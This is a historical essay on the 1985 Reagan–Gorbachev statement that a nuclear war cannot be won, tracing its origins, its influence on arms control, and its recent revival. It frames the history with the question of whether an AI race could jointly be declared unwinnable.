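# Declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won, and whether an AI race could be declared unwinnable

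## What Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985, and why it had been in doubt

At the close of their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." This sentence is now called the Reagan–Gorbachev formula. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises affirmed it in January 2022, and the presidents of the United States, China and Russia did so again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Companies and governments are now competing to build very powerful artificial intelligence, and some of those who expect that competition to end badly for everyone ask whether rival states could jointly declare it unwinnable too.

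The joint statement of 21 November 1985 is long, and the full text at the Reagan Library (1985) covers chemical weapons, air safety in the northern Pacific, new consulates in New York and Kiev, cancer research and fusion energy. Only three sentences appear under the heading "Security". In the first, the two sides agree that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the second, they recognise that "any conflict between the USSR and the U.S. could have catastrophic consequences", and stress the importance of preventing any war between them, "whether nuclear or conventional". The third is "They will not seek to achieve military superiority."

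These three parts depend on one another. A ban on nuclear war alone would have suited the side with the stronger armies, which in Europe was the Soviet Union. NATO, the Western alliance, relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons to make up the difference, so the statement also stressed preventing conventional war. The pledge on superiority deals with peacetime, when a state that keeps building until it is far ahead gives its rival reason to suspect that it expects to win, whatever its leaders sign. The formula joins a belief ("cannot be won") to a rule ("must never be fought"), and the sentence about conventional war expresses a shared concern. Only the pledge on superiority commits anyone to behave differently from one year to the next, and it has no numbers, dates or inspectors attached. The paragraph on arms talks that follows it is more specific, with a proposed cut of 50 per cent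 in nuclear arms and a promise to agree on ways of checking compliance.

### Why a nuclear war might have no winner

Whether anyone can win a nuclear war depends on whether the victim of an attack can still retaliate. A second strike is the ability to destroy an attacker after absorbing its attack. A state acquires one by putting missiles where an enemy cannot find or reach them, in submarines or hardened silos, so that enough survive. When two states both have a second strike and neither can stop the other's missiles, the result is mutual vulnerability. Strategists named this stand-off mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

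Strode's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* (1980) sets out the usual Western advice to a government in that position, which was to leave its own population undefended, as a sign that it planned no attack, and to keep a retaliatory force that could survive any surprise attack. Defending the population could look threatening because, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018) explains, a country with a working shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so a rival has to treat the building of a shield as possible preparation for war.

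A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when and why it would use its weapons. Its force posture is the weapons it builds, deploys and plans to use. Perkovich and Vaddi (2021), in a study of American nuclear policy for the Carnegie Endowment, give each of these a chapter, and another to employment guidance, the instructions that tell military planners how to use the weapons. Public statements and actual plans can differ greatly. The strategist Keith Payne (2023) cites Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, who told the public that the United States relied on the "assured destruction" of Soviet society while his actual targeting options were different. Even a president may not know how much they differ. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, the outline for a briefing on the war plan in early 1982 listed choices that military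 leaders had discarded. Reagan could not have ordered them to spare capital cities, for example, and launching American missiles while under attack had become close to automatic.

Gorbachev came to Geneva with a different idea of safety, common security, which holds that a state can be safe only if its rival is safe too. The idea came out of West European politics, and its best-known wording is from a commission under the Swedish statesman Olof Palme, which said that countries can find security only "in cooperation with their competitors, not against them". Common security goes further than mutual vulnerability. Two states can deter each other for decades while each looks for a way to become invulnerable, but a government that believes in common security has a reason not to look, because its own invulnerability would leave its rival frightened and therefore dangerous.

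Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. An AI race is a competition to reach either of these before a rival while sacrificing some caution, as when a developer cuts short its safety tests because a competitor is close behind. A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which is what most people mean by winning such a race. Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. It would spoil a victory in AI even if the rival did nothing, because the harm would come from the winner's own system, whereas a nuclear victory is spoiled by the victim's second strike.

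### The argument over winning

In the decade before the Geneva summit, influential people in both Washington and Moscow believed a nuclear war could be won, though the opposite can sound like a truism now.

Some of the disagreement was over what "winning" means. Michael Krepon's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, on Arms Control Wonk, quotes a 1956 article by Paul Nitze, an American official who helped shape nuclear policy for decades. Nitze defined winning as ending up better placed than the other side after the war. By that definition, one side could win "decisively" even if both lay in ruins, because the victor could give orders to the loser. *The Idea of Strategic Superiority*, a 1982 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, defines winning politically, as the United States attaining its objectives while the Soviet Union does not. Neither definition limits how many people can die.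 Someone who says that nuclear war has no winners is usually comparing the country after the war with the same country before it, so the two camps could agree about the damage and still disagree about victory.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, made the most influential case that Moscow believed in victory. His article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" appeared in *Commentary* in July 1977. In October, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported, he told a student dinner that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982. He explained his reasoning at more length in a later interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (1986). He said that Soviet leaders concluded after Stalin's death that nuclear weapons would decide any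 future world war, and so built large land-based missiles able to destroy most of the American retaliatory force. They also hardened their silos, built shelters for leaders, planned evacuations and put missile defences around Moscow. Pipes argued that a government that accepted mutual vulnerability would not have spent so much on surviving.

Pipes did not think the Soviet leaders wanted a war, and in the same interview he granted that both sides knew how destructive the weapons were. The claim was about what the Soviet leaders would do if war came. It still relies on inferring their beliefs from their equipment, and a government that dreads a war could also buy such equipment to survive one.

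Pipes's view moved from magazines into policy. He told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that he and Nitze had sat on a secret panel that concluded the Soviet Union had a war-fighting strategy and was building the forces to match. Jimmy Carter's incoming administration rejected this. By Pipes's account, a panel appointed by Carter's own security adviser reached much the same conclusion within a couple of years, and this led Carter to issue PD-59, his 1980 directive on nuclear strategy.

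Colin Gray, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, wanted an American equivalent. His 1979 article *Nuclear strategy* argues that if deterrence failed, a president with no theory of victory would have to surrender or fight on without a clear strategy. In *Victory is Possible*, Gray and Keith Payne (1980) urged the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping its own losses low enough to recover. The plan called for accurate missiles that could quickly destroy what the Kremlin valued most, and for defences against the missiles fired in return. In Krepon's reading, the acceptable losses ran up to 100 million American deaths. Strode reports that Gray also thought Soviet leaders feared losing political control above all, so a threat to destroy their state would frighten them more than a threat to kill their citizens.

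Critics attacked both the arithmetic of war-winning plans and the concept of victory. Beres (1983), in *Victory Is Not Possible*, objected that such plans would deter Moscow no better than existing strategy did, and that their advocates overlooked the medical evidence on death, injury and disease. A writer in The New York Review of Books cited the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who held that nobody in his senses starts a war without knowing what he means to achieve by it, and asked what victory would be worth against an enemy able to retaliate in kind. Krepon adds a practical objection, which seems to me the hardest to answer. The Kremlin could cancel any American gain by adding warheads or making its missiles harder to hit, and each new defence gave it a reason to do so. Gray was right that deterrence might fail and that a president would then need some aim, but it does not follow that a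 winning plan was possible.

Soviet officers, meanwhile, wrote openly about victory, and Strode's essay collects the main texts. V. D. Sokolovskii, the leading Soviet strategist of the 1960s, dismissed as unscientific the idea that new weapons had changed the nature of war as a continuation of politics. Major General Bochkarev, writing in the journal *Military Thought* in September 1968, rejected mutual assured destruction as the product of confused bourgeois thinkers and called for defences and superiority. A. A. Sidorenko described nuclear missiles as a way to reverse a losing battle quickly. From this literature Strode drew four conditions of victory: defeating the enemy's military potential, seizing strategic areas, occupying territory and installing friendly communist governments. Strode concluded that Soviet leaders would not hesitate to strike first once they judged a nuclear war inevitable.

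The politicians in Moscow spoke differently. In a speech at Tula in January 1977, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader until 1982, dismissed as absurd the charge that his country sought superiority in order to strike first. At the Party congress of February 1981 he called it dangerous madness to count on victory in a nuclear war. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* records that he used the words "unwinnable" and "madness" several times, and that five months before his death he promised the United Nations that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. In a televised speech in November 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan acknowledged that Soviet leaders had over the years "expressed a sober view of nuclear war".

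American readers had to decide which Soviet statements to believe. Strode trusted the officers' writings because they matched Soviet weapons and exercises. But *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that Soviet military doctrine had a political side, which the Party set and which took precedence, and a military-technical side, which covered how to fight. Officers who wrote about winning were doing their job on the technical side. Their textbooks are therefore weaker evidence of what the country intended, though this does not settle what the Politburo believed. Strode too counted preventing nuclear war among the major goals of Soviet policy.

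An outsider reading American documents in 1982 would have had the same trouble. On 30 May, Richard Halloran reported in *The New York Times* on a leaked Pentagon plan, the Defense Guidance for 1984 to 1988. As he recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, the planners accepted that a nuclear conflict could be long, and wrote that the United States "must prevail" in one and end the fighting on favourable terms. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had approved the 125-page document, and it represented the official view of the American military establishment, according to an open letter to him in The New York Review of Books. In August the press reported a further master plan; The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon A-plan reported, giving US edge on USSR* mentions $18 billion for communications that could endure a protracted nuclear war. Weinberger said that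 month that a defence secretary who was not planning to prevail ought to be impeached.

### Reagan's sentence before Geneva

Reagan had already said in public that nobody could win a nuclear war. The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Boston Review, traces the idea to a press conference on 31 March 1982, when a reporter asked whether a nuclear war was winnable. "I don't believe there could be any winners," Reagan replied, adding that everybody would be a loser.

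The formula appears to date from a radio address of 17 April 1982, six weeks before Halloran's story, in which Reagan made a case for more weapons. The transcript at the Reagan Library (1982) has exactly the words used at Geneva: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had had to recognise this. He told people protesting against nuclear war "I'm with you", then spent most of the address explaining why he would not do what they asked. He said that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in the 1970s, so a freeze on nuclear weapons would lock in its lead, and that the United States had to rebuild before it could bargain.

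Reagan changed the wording slightly on 11 November 1983, when he told Japan's parliament that a nuclear war "can never be won and must never be fought" (*Address Before the Japanese Diet in Tokyo*, 1983). He gave the statement more weight this time, calling it the only policy that could preserve civilisation, and added that nuclear weapons had no value except to ensure that nobody could ever use them. Krepon's *The Canonical Affirmation* (Stimson Center, 2019) dates the sentence's first use to this speech, but Reagan had first used it nineteen months earlier.

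Reagan had returned to "cannot" by his State of the Union address of 25 January 1984. In that speech, collected in *State of the Union Addresses of Ronald Reagan*, he spoke directly to the people of the Soviet Union and asked whether it would not be better to do away with nuclear weapons entirely. He addressed them again on 9 November 1985, ten days before the summit, over the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster. "I have said many times and will say again to you," he began, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won (Reagan, 1985, *Radio Address to the Nation and the World*). He then expressed the hope of getting rid of nuclear weapons, "in part by finding a reliable defense against them", which was the project that most alarmed the Soviet government.

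### What moved Reagan

Wittner gives the credit to the antinuclear movement. The administration arrived in 1981 with little interest in arms control, and Reagan later recalled people in the Pentagon "who thought in terms of fighting and winning a nuclear war". Then the nuclear freeze campaign spread across the United States, and huge crowds marched in Western Europe against new American missiles. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a White House group to fight the freeze. He said its officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department were each ordered to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. The effort began in the spring of 1982, around the time of the April address. That summer Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. Two years later Reagan's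 campaign strategist still regarded fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability".

This is good evidence about why Reagan kept saying the sentence in public, but weaker evidence about why he believed it. Two and a half weeks before the radio address, he had told reporters in answer to a question that everyone would lose, and Wittner too accepts that he had personal qualms about nuclear weapons. Reagan's aides thought that he knew too little about the war plan, and in February 1982 his new security adviser, William Clark, arranged for him to be briefed on how it worked. A command exercise followed. Both came only weeks before his first public remarks on the subject, which suggests but does not prove that they influenced him.

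The war scare of 1983 came too late to explain why Reagan first said the sentence, but it may explain why he began addressing it to the Soviet people. In November of that year NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Krepon writes that Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a coming attack, including the number of lights on at the Pentagon late at night and the activity at blood banks. The exercise was under way when Reagan spoke in Tokyo. Nine days after the speech, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear strike on Kansas City, to 100 million viewers. Reagan had seen it in advance. Late in the year, Krepon writes, he began to appreciate how much his rhetoric, his military build-up and American exercises near Soviet territory had disturbed the Politburo. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory address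 on relations with Moscow, and nine days later he made his appeal to the Soviet people. But 1984 was an election year, and Wittner can explain the same speeches by the polls.

Research on nuclear winter reached the public in the same autumn. Carl Sagan and other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill the continents and ruin harvests. If they were right, a nuclear war would be unwinnable even without retaliation, because a perfect first strike might still destroy the country that launched it. Loss of control would likewise make an AI race unwinnable. The Pentagon commissioned work on nuclear winter. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a 73-page study from 1985, which warned that moving city dwellers to the countryside, a staple of civil defence, would not necessarily improve their long-term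 chances. In an interview with *The New York Times* in February 1985, Reagan cited scientists who thought that a nuclear war would have no victor, and compared its effects to the volcanic "year without a summer" of the nineteenth century. By then he had been saying for almost three years that a nuclear war cannot be won, so the research can only have reinforced his view.

### How the sentence got into the joint statement

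Neither government expected much from Geneva. American and Soviet officials had drafted final statements before earlier summits, but they did not draft one this time because the Americans objected, according to the National Security Archive's guide to the declassified papers (2005). On the afternoon of 20 November, in their fourth full session, Reagan and Gorbachev first discussed whether to issue a joint statement. After dinner that night they went over a prepared text, and it came out the next day.

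The guide does not identify which delegation proposed the formula, and the only objection it records is the American one to an advance draft. The words were Reagan's, unchanged from April 1982, but the Archive's historians list the statement among the things that Gorbachev "did obtain" at a summit where he failed to get what he had mainly come for. The likeliest explanation is that the Soviet side wanted both leaders to put their names to Reagan's own sentence, and that American officials could not easily reject words from a State of the Union address. The statement's other two parts sound more like Gorbachev. In his first letter to Reagan, on 24 March 1985, he wrote that a nuclear war would have "catastrophic consequences for both sides", and the joint statement also uses the word "catastrophic". Security on equal terms, with neither side seeking superiority, was a recurring theme of the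 letters that followed.

Gorbachev had come to Geneva mainly to end the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to build a shield against missiles, and he pressed the point through most of the sessions. Reagan answered that the United States would never use SDI to launch a first strike and would share the technology once it worked. Gorbachev did not believe the offer to share, and said there would be no cuts in strategic weapons if the Americans went ahead. They left without settling the dispute. Yet both agreed to the pledge not to seek military superiority, presumably because Gorbachev saw a shield as a bid for superiority and Reagan did not see it as a weapon at all.

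The two leaders described the summit differently at home. Gorbachev emphasized the sentence about nuclear war and played down the quarrel over SDI. Reagan presented the meeting as a victory in which he had held on to SDI and pressed the Soviet leader on human rights. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Party official who had helped draft the Soviet positions, wrote in his diary on 24 November that the military balance had not changed, yet a turning point was noticeable because the leaders had understood that nobody would start a nuclear war. Gorbachev was much more guarded when he spoke to a Party conference four days later. He told the audience that the main American positions had not changed, that Reagan was "maneuvering", and that the work of the Soviet defence industry remained "sacred".

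## The view that the statement helped to end the nuclear arms race

Gorbachev (2019) called the Reagan–Gorbachev formula the main idea that had guided the two governments to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. He wrote this in *A Nuclear Arms Race Will Produce No Winners*, as the United States prepared to leave the treaty. The European Leadership Network, a think tank that wanted other nuclear powers to repeat the formula, says it "paved the way" for both the INF treaty and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

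Anyone who credits the statement with helping to end the arms race has to explain how it changed what people did, since it did not itself destroy any missiles. Gorbachev could have used it against Soviet officials who wanted to keep building weapons. Negotiators could have reasoned that if nobody can win, extra warheads are useless and a government can safely give up more than its rival. The public and allies on both sides could have learned from it what the leaders believed. And once a president had signed it, any official who talked of prevailing in a nuclear war would have embarrassed him.

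### An argument for Gorbachev to use at home

Gorbachev won no limits on SDI at the Geneva summit, so the formula was his best result. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Soviet guidelines for the summit had listed it as the most Moscow could get from Reagan's government. After the summit, the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, passed a resolution that called the leaders' understanding about nuclear war "extremely important" (DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library, has a translation). In Zubok's account, it was only after Geneva that Gorbachev felt free to work out a new idea of security that suited his plans for reform.

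The timing of Gorbachev's next move supports this. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe how a few Soviet General Staff officers under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev secretly wrote a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in the spring and summer of 1985. The officers held it back until they thought their own leaders would accept it and the Americans might listen. Viktor Starodubov, a general who worked on arms control, recalled that they judged the moment right once Gorbachev had met Reagan. The plan went to the Politburo in early January 1986, and Gorbachev published it on 15 January. The superpowers would first halve their strategic weapons, meaning those that could reach each other's territory, and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990, and the last weapons would be eliminated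 by the end of the century.

Three days later Anatoly Chernyaev, who had written after Geneva that nobody would start a nuclear war, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, and that there was no risk in it "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Admirers of the formula likewise argue that a leader who is sure neither side will start a war can stop matching his rival weapon for weapon.

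Akhromeyev's officers reasoned differently. By Starodubov's account, the marshal calculated that if the Americans did accept the abolition plan, the Soviet Union could fully use its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev thought Gorbachev had used the plan for his own ends, because officers who had written it could hardly object to deep cuts. If Grachev was right, the plan helped Gorbachev overcome military resistance more than the statement did.

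The belief behind the formula was also not new in Moscow. Soviet war plans for Europe had assumed advances of 150 kilometres a day, but Savranskaya and Blanton cite General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 which found that even 50 was impossible on a nuclear battlefield, where most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine still required planners to assume victory in their scenarios, so the finding stayed inside the General Staff. Zubok writes that the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. One of Reagan's advisers was mistaken to see Gorbachev's signature as "a major reversal of Soviet policy". Brezhnev had said much the same in 1981, and his government had gone on building weapons. Unlike Brezhnev, Gorbachev made the statement jointly with an American president and had a programme of reform that he wanted to pay for.

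Gorbachev soon extended the idea, telling senior diplomats in a closed speech in late May 1986 that neither a world war nor the arms race could be won. Yet in October, preparing for his next meeting with Reagan, he warned his advisers that without compromise the country would be drawn into an arms race beyond its strength, "and we will lose this race". The two statements are consistent only if he meant that the race could have a loser but no winner. He gave the October version when he had to persuade colleagues to make concessions. That matters for applying the formula to AI, because the proposal is to declare a race unwinnable, which Reagan and Gorbachev did not do at Geneva.

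### Reykjavik and the meaning of superiority

The two leaders met again at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The records of their talks are the best test of whether negotiators reasoned from the formula. Neither man quoted it in the first two sessions or in the last. They did quote the Geneva statement's most specific promise, the 50 per cent cut. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the first session, Reagan complained that Soviet negotiators had since proposed a limit of 6,400 to 6,800 warheads, where the Americans wanted 4,500. Gorbachev replied that his government wanted 50 per cent and no less.

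Gorbachev did reason from the pledge on superiority. He told Reagan that morning that one-sided proposals would look like an attempt to gain superiority and ruin the chance of agreement, so the two sides had to be equal at every stage of the cuts. He also made offers that suggest he had stopped believing in exact balance. He agreed to leave British and French missiles out of the count, and to cut the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington. He had explained the logic to former president Richard Nixon earlier that year. A country that kept arming while its rival did nothing would still gain nothing, he said, because the weaker side could set off its weapons on its own soil and slowly kill both. Paul Nitze, a member of the American team who had defined what it would mean to win a nuclear war thirty years before, called the Soviet offer the best in 25 years, according to Hunt and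 Reynolds in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*.

Gorbachev made the offer on condition that both governments promise to stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and keep research on space weapons inside laboratories during that time. The treaty limited missile defences so that each side stayed open to retaliation. A shield that can stop a few hundred warheads helps a country facing a thousand far more than one facing ten thousand. Deep cuts would therefore have made SDI more valuable to the Americans, and Gorbachev's briefing papers warned that cuts without limits on SDI would help the United States towards "a decisive military advantage".

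Reagan echoed the Geneva pledge in the second session, saying "We are not building it for superiority," according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He repeated his Geneva offer to share the shield, and said he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously from a government that would not sell his country oil-drilling equipment or milk factories. He added that SDI did not worry him militarily, since the Soviet Union could answer it by other means. His difficulty was persuading his people and his allies to start disarming while the ABM Treaty fell apart.

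By the last session the two men were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons within ten years. According to the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan asked whether they meant all nuclear explosive devices, including bombs and battlefield weapons. Gorbachev said they could list them all, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Then let's do it." The deal then failed over whether the text would confine testing to the laboratory. Reagan said he could not understand how Gorbachev could think he wanted "some special military advantage". Gorbachev said he would look a fool in Moscow if he accepted.

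Reagan and Gorbachev both insisted that they were keeping the Geneva pledge. The pledge, which did not define superiority, gave Gorbachev a basis for his complaint about SDI but gave neither man a way to settle it. Soviet officials kept citing Geneva to criticize Reagan. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gennady Gerasimov, 1987* (1987), the Soviet spokesman said that Reagan had agreed at Geneva to prevent an arms race in space and then, at Reykjavik, had refused to keep his word.

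### What the two sides destroyed

Gorbachev had insisted on treating his Reykjavik proposals as a single package. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo agreed to untie it and negotiate on medium-range missiles alone, with no American concession on SDI in return. The way was then open to the INF treaty, which the two leaders signed in Washington that December. Savranskaya and Blanton give the numbers of missiles destroyed:

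| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and it agreed to inspections more intrusive than the Americans were willing to accept themselves. The hardest concession was the Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's threshold of 500. Gorbachev agreed in April 1987 to include it, without telling Akhromeyev, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 of them. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called this a "state crime". Weeks later Mathias Rust, a young West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the humiliation to replace Sokolov. The Soviet military had less cause to complain about the Oka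 than it seemed, since a briefing paper from that October put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres.

At their Moscow summit in mid-1988, the two leaders repeated all three parts of the Geneva security text, including the pledge not to seek military superiority, in a statement that Alpha History reprints. The formula entered a treaty with START I in July 1991, after Reagan had left office. The preamble in the US State Department's *START Treaty* describes both parties as conscious that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Negotiators had therefore used the words as a premise, at least formally, though the preamble does not mention superiority.

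START I gave each side seven years to cut its deployed missiles and heavy bombers, in three steps, to 1,600 carrying 6,000 warheads. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. This partly explains why the promised 50 per cent cut had become so much smaller by the time the treaty was signed. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* puts the real cut in long-range warheads at 15 per cent for the United States and 25 per cent for the Soviet Union, with modernisation still permitted. Both countries later went well below the treaty's limits, as NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear dangers, points out.

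Total stockpiles fell most steeply starting in the autumn of 1991, when both governments withdrew thousands of short-range weapons as the Soviet Union was coming apart. By the Pentagon's declassified count, the United States had about 23,000 warheads of all kinds in 1985, 19,000 in 1991 and fewer than 14,000 in 1992. Independent estimates put the Soviet peak at about 40,000 in 1986, with most of the decline after 1991. Gorbachev correctly wrote in 2019 that the two states had cut their weapons by more than 80 per cent from the Cold War peak. In the six years after Geneva, the growth stopped and the first cuts began, which was unprecedented but a smaller achievement than the 80 per cent suggests.

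### Publics, allies and talk of victory

Some American officials learned something new about Moscow from the formula, as the surprise of Reagan's adviser shows. Soviet officials learned less about Washington from it, because Reagan had been saying the same words since 1982. Gorbachev left Geneva still unsure whether SDI was a fantasy, a bargaining device or preparation for a first strike, and the question troubled him throughout 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton find that his fear had faded by early 1987, which they attribute to Soviet scientists' doubts that SDI would work and to the trust that had grown over two summits.

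Allies were harder to convince than the public. When Reagan consulted them about the abolition plan of January 1986, all but the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, opposed it. Their defence still rested on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first, so they were somewhat worried that Reagan seemed to mean "must never be fought". Western Europeans doubted the Soviet side too. In the spring of 1987 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Gorbachev in Moscow that his forces in Europe frightened people who remembered the Soviet invasions of 1956 and 1968. He repeated her point to the Politburo several times. Apparently he had not realised how little a signed promise would reassure people who feared those forces.

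There is some evidence that the formula made it harder to take the opposite position in public. On the day Gorbachev published his abolition plan, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". In February, when officials wanted to dismiss the plan as a publicity stunt, he overruled them and told them to reply that the United States shared the goal. After declaring for four years that nuclear war must never be fought, he could not easily dismiss a plan to get rid of the weapons. But his own convictions would have led him to the same response. Two days after the plan appeared, Shultz told the State Department's arms-control officials, most of whom disliked abolition, that the president thought it "a hell of a good idea".

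Reagan still spoke of victory over Soviet communism. At the third Reykjavik session, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev objected that Reagan had just reaffirmed his Westminster speech, which had predicted that Soviet communism would end up on the ash heap of history. The statement ruled out winning a nuclear war, so Reagan could sign it and still intend to win the Cold War.

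### Other explanations

Soviet economic strain is the most common rival explanation. Hunt and Reynolds put military spending at 20 to 30 per cent of the country's output, and Gorbachev told his colleagues before Reykjavik that a new round of the arms race would put unbelievable pressure on the economy. Strain explains why he wanted the race to stop better than it explains the terms he accepted. Soviet designers thought they could counter SDI for about a tenth of what it would cost the Americans, so SDI was not forcing him to make a deal. The INF treaty cannot have saved much money at first either, since the missiles already existed and the Oka was expensive to destroy. The economy had also been in trouble under Brezhnev, who kept building weapons.

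Gorbachev's convictions predate Geneva. He had read the research on nuclear winter, and in an exercise that simulated an attack he refused to order retaliation, saying that he would not press the button "even for training purposes". Chernyaev had sketched much of the later policy in 1982, including the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 strengthened these convictions and spread them. "Just a puff and we can all feel what nuclear war would be like," Gorbachev told the Politburo. Zubok argues that the accident ended Gorbachev's indecision and allowed him to discredit the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. But the accident cannot explain the abolition plan, because he had published it three months earlier.

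Gorbachev also credited personal trust. Eight years before he called the formula the guiding idea, he wrote in The Moscow Times (2011) that the trust and understanding built at Reykjavik had prepared the way for the INF treaty and START I. Both accounts are late recollections, each written in support of a cause. They are compatible, but they show how far his account of the reasons could shift. He was less warm at the time, telling the Politburo after Reykjavik that Reagan "appears to be a liar", but four months later he untied the package anyway.

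The documents suggest that this decision, which made the INF treaty possible, had more to do with American politics. That was the main subject of a memorandum that Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him on 25 February 1987, the day before the Politburo agreed. Yakovlev argued that the Republican right was strong and a presidential election was coming, so Gorbachev had to settle the smaller treaty quickly if he hoped to sign a large one with Reagan.

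Historians who have worked through these papers disagree about which causes to emphasise. Zubok gives most weight to Gorbachev's reform programme and personality. Hunt and Reynolds stress the summits and the conversations between Reagan and Gorbachev, who often defied their own advisers. Savranskaya and Blanton go further back, to Soviet planners who had privately given up on victory before Gorbachev took office. None of them treats the formula as a main cause.

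### If Geneva had produced no such sentence

The summit could easily have produced no such statement, because the delegations arrived without a draft. The arms talks had opened in March 1985, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, and would have continued anyway. Reagan had proposed in November 1981 that both sides scrap all their medium-range missiles, which is in substance what the INF treaty did. Akhromeyev's officers had finished their plan to abolish nuclear weapons and were waiting for the leaders to meet. Gorbachev learned from talking to Reagan that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he would have learned this whatever they signed.

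Without the statement, though, he would have had only a promise of more summits and an agreement in principle on cuts to show the Party, because he had also failed to get Reagan to reaffirm an earlier treaty limiting strategic arms. He might have waited longer to announce the abolition plan, or faced more doubt when he did. A delay could have mattered, because he and Reagan had only three years left in office together and the INF treaty took two of them.

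The statement probably made the months after Geneva easier for Gorbachev, but no decision in the minutes, diaries and Politburo papers of the next six years clearly depended on it. The end of the arms race is much harder to explain without the belief that the statement expressed. A Soviet leader who thought that a nuclear war could be won would not have given up two missiles for every one the Americans scrapped. But Gorbachev's colleagues had stopped believing that a nuclear war could be won before he met Reagan.

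## The view that the statement costs its signers nothing

American and Russian presidents did not jointly repeat the Reagan–Gorbachev formula for three decades after the START I treaty of 1991. Since June 2021 leaders of the nuclear powers have affirmed it together several times, and no arms agreement has followed. Sceptics argue that a leader can sign the statement whether or not he means it, because signing does not oblige him to retire a weapon, change a war plan or stay out of a war. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because it costs the speaker nothing whether it is true or false.

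### The revival in June 2021

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Four months earlier they had extended New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, until February 2026. In the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021), they reaffirmed the "principle" that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue to prepare for future arms control. Officials met three times. The United States broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), an article from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms reductions.

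Biden's officials did not explain why they had revived the sentence. *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, described the debate among experts. Supporters hoped that the sentence would make nuclear weapons look less valuable and so discourage other states from seeking them. Critics replied that Reagan and Gorbachev had been thinking of an all-out war between superpowers, and that ruling out nuclear use in a regional conflict could make it harder to deter a large conventional attack. According to the briefing, the statement might serve Biden's aim of reducing the role of nuclear weapons "without foreshadowing any changes in the U.S. nuclear posture", and sceptics complain about this lack of change.

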